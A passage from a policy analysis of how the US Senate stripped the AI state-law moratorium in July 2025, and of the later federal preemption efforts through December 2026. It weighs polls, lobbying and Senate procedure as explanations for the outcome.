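It is hard to tell which pressure moved Blackburn. The phone calls, the legal analysis and the coalition's letter all came within about a day, and much of what is known about the Bannon-Davis campaign comes from Bannon and Davis, who had an interest in taking credit. Her complaint about the language fits the legal criticism at least as well as it fits their campaign. On the Senate floor, she regretted not finding a compromise that would protect governors, state legislators, attorneys general and the House members who had raised concerns. In Blackburn (2025),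 *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, published a week later, she again cited the attorneys general and governors, and wrote that states should be free to act until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation". She therefore objected to preempting state laws before a federal law could replace them.

### Four Republicans

Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already filed an amendment to delete the whole section. Blackburn then joined Cantwell in offering another amendment to do the same. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) also lists Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, as a sponsor and includes thanks to Markey for his part. The amendment came up during the vote-a-rama, the long run of amendment votes before the Senate passes a reconciliation bill.

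The moratorium was already in the bill, so its opponents needed a majority to take it out. An amendment fails on a tie, so even if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove it, they would need four Republicans to join them. Later the same morning, three Republicans, Collins, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and Rand Paul of Kentucky, voted for a Democratic amendment on White House budget office funding, and it failed 50 to 50 (Senate Press Gallery, 2025).

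At least four Republicans were known to oppose the moratorium. Perrigo and Chow name Blackburn, Paul and Josh Hawley of Missouri, and The Verge's *Senate drops AI moratorium* report adds Collins to the early defectors. The Congressional Record entry shows that Murkowski cosponsored Blackburn's amendment, but not whether she joined before the outcome was clear.

*AI moratorium stripped from BBB* (Mowshowitz, 2025) quotes a reporter who counted three likely Republican opponents on Monday night, rather than four, just after Blackburn backed out. The reporter thought Cruz could still win if he prevented further defections or found a Democrat to work with. Cruz said, "The night is young." Davis responded to the reporter's count by saying there were more than three.

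Blackburn's decision was therefore pivotal. While she supported the deal, Democrats and the other three named Republican opponents could produce only a tie, and some form of the moratorium would have survived. Once she withdrew her support, opponents had 51 votes, provided that every Democrat and all four Republicans voted against it. Cruz later said the deal "would have passed easily", but that seems too confident. If Collins, Hawley and Paul had joined every Democrat in voting against it, the deal would have had 50 votes and needed Vice President JD Vance to break the tie.

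Republican leaders had another reason to end the dispute. The Senate passed the final bill 51 to 50, with Vance breaking a tie after Collins, Paul and Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no. A fourth Republican no vote would have defeated it. The bill then had to return to the House, which had passed its own version by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had said she would have voted against that version if she had known the moratorium was in it.

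### From 51 to 99

Cruz spoke at 4:04 a.m. on July 1, withdrawing the compromise and blaming its failure on "outside interests", naming China, several Democratic politicians and the leader of a teachers' union. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) points out that he did not mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had opposed the moratorium. He then said that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a roll call. Voting began at 4:09 and the result came at 4:24, with 99 senators, including Cruz, voting to remove the moratorium.

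Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst who had supported the moratorium, argued that the vote was a face-saving exercise. In comments quoted by Mowshowitz, he said that Republican leaders wanted a 100 to 0 result to reunite their members before the vote on the whole bill, and that opponents had won a very close fight. Chilson had an obvious reason to play down the defeat, but the floor debate supports much of what he said. Cruz had conceded before the vote began, and senators who still liked the moratorium had nothing to gain by defending it on the record. Chilson's claim about a planned 100 to 0 vote fits the debate less well, because Cruz proposed a vote with no individual tally and Blackburn insisted on recording each senator's vote.

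The 99 votes therefore included convinced opponents, supporters who had given up and probably some senators who did not care much either way. No roll call shows how many senators were in each group, because the Senate never voted on the compromise or the ten-year version while either still had a chance. The best evidence of how many Republicans were firmly opposed is the list of four or five names from before the vote. Others may have kept quiet, so the actual number could be higher.

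Tillis cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, and nobody has convincingly explained why. Someone familiar with the matter told Perrigo and Chow that his vote may have been a mistake. Mowshowitz wrote that Tillis was voting against every amendment on principle, but gave no source. The Press Gallery log counts against that explanation, because at 1:53 a.m. every Republican, including Tillis, voted to waive a budget rule so that an amendment on teachers could go ahead. Brown and O'Brien note that Tillis also opposed the wider bill, but so did Collins and Paul, who both voted to remove the moratorium.

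## Did public opinion defeat the moratorium?

Several opponents of the moratorium have described its defeat as a victory for the public. The Institute for Family Studies wrote that it failed "after serious popular backlash". Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) cites polls favoring AI regulation and a nearly unanimous Congress, and argues that Trump defied voters by trying again. In the AI Now Institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era*, Amba Kak attributes a wider coalition for regulation to "real anxieties" among people of all classes. She adds that people find it easier to agree on what they don't want than on what they do.

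Public opinion defeated the moratorium only if most voters opposed it, senators knew this, and knowing it changed some of their votes. Polls suggest that most voters opposed the House version, but it is less clear that they cared much about it or that their views influenced any senators.

### How much voters cared

Most voters had probably never heard of the moratorium when the House passed it, as the Institute for Family Studies acknowledged, and many still had no opinion in June. In a June 2025 poll by KFF, a health policy organization, only half the public had heard "a lot" or "some" about the 940-page budget bill, of which the moratorium was one section.

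The best evidence that voters cared comes from Echelon's May poll. Common Sense Media reports that 52% of voters said the provision made them less likely to support the budget bill, while 15% said more likely. But the 52% doesn't measure how many supporters the bill lost, because a Democrat who already opposed it could truthfully answer "less likely". The announcement doesn't break this answer down by party.

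In a November poll by Demand Progress, 46% of likely voters said they would be less likely to vote for their member of Congress if that member supported a bill to block state AI laws, while 30% said more likely and 25% were unsure. Among Republicans, 40% said less likely and 35% more likely, so a Republican senator concerned mainly with a primary had little to fear. The gap was wider among independents, at 49% to 25%.

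Questions like these tend to exaggerate how much an issue matters to voters, because they ask about it in isolation, while people voting in a real election also think about parties, prices and the candidates. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that AI was rarely the headline issue in the 2026 midterm campaign, even after a year and a half of fights over state AI laws. Some people may still have based their vote on AI, but these polls cannot show how many.

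### What reached the senators

Opponents made sure senators heard about the polls. On June 17, 2025, Common Sense Media and its allies publicized a petition with more than 60,000 signatures and cited Echelon's results beside it. James Steyer told senators that "the American people hate the ban". Phone calls to senators followed near the end. Mike Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts with their senators, which would average 90 per senator. That is Davis's own count, and it is better evidence of how well a podcast can mobilize its audience than of what most voters thought.

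So senators had good reason to believe that the moratorium was unpopular. It is much harder to show that this belief changed votes, and the timing counts against it. Common Sense Media had published Echelon's results a month before Marsha Blackburn made her deal with Ted Cruz. Public opinion can't have moved much in the day or so before she abandoned the deal, but lawyers, advocacy groups and conservative activists all attacked it in that time.

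Blackburn had hoped the deal would help the Kids Online Safety Act. After she backed out, Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that her reversal had "frozen whatever momentum was left" for that bill. Her willingness to risk setting back the bill suggests that her objection to the wording was serious. Her office also disputed Nguyen's account that Steve Bannon had persuaded her.

Transformer gives organized groups, including Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for Law & AI, much of the credit for defeating the moratorium. On this account, the moratorium lost because it threatened child-safety and likeness laws that Blackburn had thought were safe. This explanation fits the sequence of events better than a general backlash does. The governors and attorneys general had also made it easier for Republicans to vote no, and opponents needed only four Republican votes.

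Trump's silence probably also helped defeat the moratorium. Nguyen reports a rumor on the last night that the president would make a statement at 1 a.m., which would have given Republicans political cover to vote for it. No statement came, and by 4 a.m. they had given up. The White House also wanted the whole bill passed by July 4, so it had little time to rescue one section.

Public opinion was still relevant. Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium, told the Associated Press that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans was "the differentiating factor". Davis's slogan about an "AI amnesty" would not have persuaded an audience that trusted technology companies. In the Demand Progress poll, 61% of Republicans worried that the government would regulate business too much, but 62% worried that it would not regulate AI enough. In Echelon's poll, 68% of Republicans said Congress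 should not block state laws because doing so could roll back protections for children.

Most plausibly, public opinion made the moratorium hard to defend and organized opponents took advantage of this. Governors and attorneys general, who have to win elections, may also have been passing on what they heard from voters. If so, the public deserves some of the credit for the state officials' campaign, but nobody has measured how much.

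### The defense bill

Republican leaders were ready to revive the moratorium within five months of the Senate vote, sooner than one might expect if public opinion had defeated it. Two days after the vote, Kohler (2025) wrote in *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?* that opposition from Republican governors and the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, could deter lawmakers from trying again soon.

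In November 2025, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, showed interest in adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were "again shopping language" to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Opponents quickly regrouped, with Demand Progress leading a coalition of more than 250 groups and a campaign that sent Congress more than 61,000 petition messages. UnHerd (2025) lists governors as different as Gavin Newsom of California, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas among the opponents.

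The attempt failed, as one would expect if Congress feared the voters, but Senate procedure explains the result about as well. The defense bill did not go through reconciliation, so it needed 60 Senate votes, and Republicans could not pass it without Democrats. Kohler had pointed out in July that preemption would need either another reconciliation bill or a bipartisan compromise.

Democratic leaders did not act as if voters were watching closely. On December 1, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries avoided taking a position on the moratorium, saying it "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet". The Institute for Family Studies had already published a poll in which 70% of Harris voters opposed the idea.

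Demand Progress's own poll suggests why a Democrat might hesitate. Only 46% of respondents wanted Democrats to refuse to support the defense bill if it blocked state AI laws, while 37% wanted them to pass it as written. But if the dispute delayed the bill, 49% would have blamed Republicans and 34% Democrats. Blocking preemption was therefore fairly safe for Democrats, but few had reason to think it would win an election.

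### The president acts alone

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of their federal broadband (BEAD) money. Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws.

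Congress had refused to block state laws, and the president tried to do it anyway, so public opinion seems to have restrained Congress more. But this comparison somewhat overstates the effect of public opinion. Trump needed no votes in Congress for an executive order and cannot run for another term. The order was also much weaker than a statute, since state laws remained in force unless a court struck them down or the state backed off, and that made it easier for him to ignore the polls.

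The White House made one concession to the objections that had defeated the moratorium. It said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Trump voters later shifted toward blocking state laws. If they did so because they were following the president, their opinion did little to restrain him.

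Trump's threat did not deter most states. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told ABC News that state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Both Republican-led and Democratic-led states restricted how chatbots may interact with people, especially children. In Illinois, legislators of both parties voted almost unanimously to require developers of large AI models to plan against catastrophes and hire independent auditors to check that they follow their plans. The bill's sponsor, Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat, saying Illinois is "pretty independent."

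Colorado did retreat, replacing its 2024 AI law with one that relies mainly on notices to consumers. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on May 14, 2026, and EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Broadband Breakfast reports that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both sued and that no court had yet ruled on the suits. This conflicts with ABC News, which saw no indication a month after the signing that the administration had challenged any state's AI law in court, but Broadband Breakfast's account is later and more specific. Even if the suits added pressure, Polis had doubted the original law since signing it.

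The administration kept trying to limit state AI laws, both through Congress and without it. In March 2026 it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC responded that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

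### Preemption with federal rules attached

Supporters of preemption can reasonably reply that the polls may record weak views, since many people had never thought about the subject and a change of wording erased most of the opposition's lead. Most voters also chose a national policy over fifty state policies when TechNet asked. Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump, told the Associated Press that AI needs "one set of rules, not 50". On this view, voters disliked a long pause on state laws without federal rules to replace them, and would accept preemption if it came with those rules.

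The first half of the reply is partly right, but weak opinions don't amount to support for preemption, and the people with strong opinions also leaned against it. In the Demand Progress poll, 24% said they would be "much less likely" to vote for a member who backed a block on state laws, while 10% said "much more likely". More voters in that poll wanted national rules to be a floor for state laws than a ceiling.

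On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had defended the moratorium in 2025, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use and deploy models.

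In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model escaping human oversight. They could have owed up to $1 million a day for violations. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards, but the draft would have overridden frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

The federal rules attracted some Democrats, three of whom released the draft with three Republicans. The moratorium, by contrast, had been put by Republicans in a bill designed to pass without Democratic votes. Outside Congress, the change won over few earlier opponents. Brad Carson, who had seen "room for a debate" about limited preemption in 2025, called this version a "generational mistake" that would make minimum standards the maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety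 group, praised the draft for addressing catastrophic risk but still opposed preemption.

Opponents again used polls. The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports surveys of likely voters in both members' districts. In Obernolte's, 56% opposed efforts to "weaken" California's laws on catastrophic risk, and 43% said they would be less likely to support a candidate who backed such efforts. In Trahan's, the figures were 63% and 58%. The group conducted both surveys in May, before the draft came out, and few people will say they want to weaken a law against catastrophes, so the results are weak evidence of how voters would have judged the actual exchange of state laws for federal ones.

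The draft also partly tests a guess Transformer made in July 2025, that a moratorium would have passed if it had covered only laws on extreme risks and left out child safety. The 2026 draft came fairly close to that design and drew heavy criticism from both parties, so the guess looks too confident. But the draft's failure to pass is weak evidence against the guess, because Congress was passing very little on AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

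Obernolte and Trahan then narrowed their proposal. Their FRONTIER Act would bar new state obligations on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill explicitly exempts general laws, protections for minors and rules for those who use or deploy AI. On November 19, 2026, after the midterms, Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive.

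As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law to preempt state AI laws, and Democrats were due to take control of both chambers in January. Trahan's floor would probably be easier to defend to voters than the moratorium was. It would also give companies much less of what they wanted from preemption, since states could still go beyond the federal rules and companies would have to track which states did.
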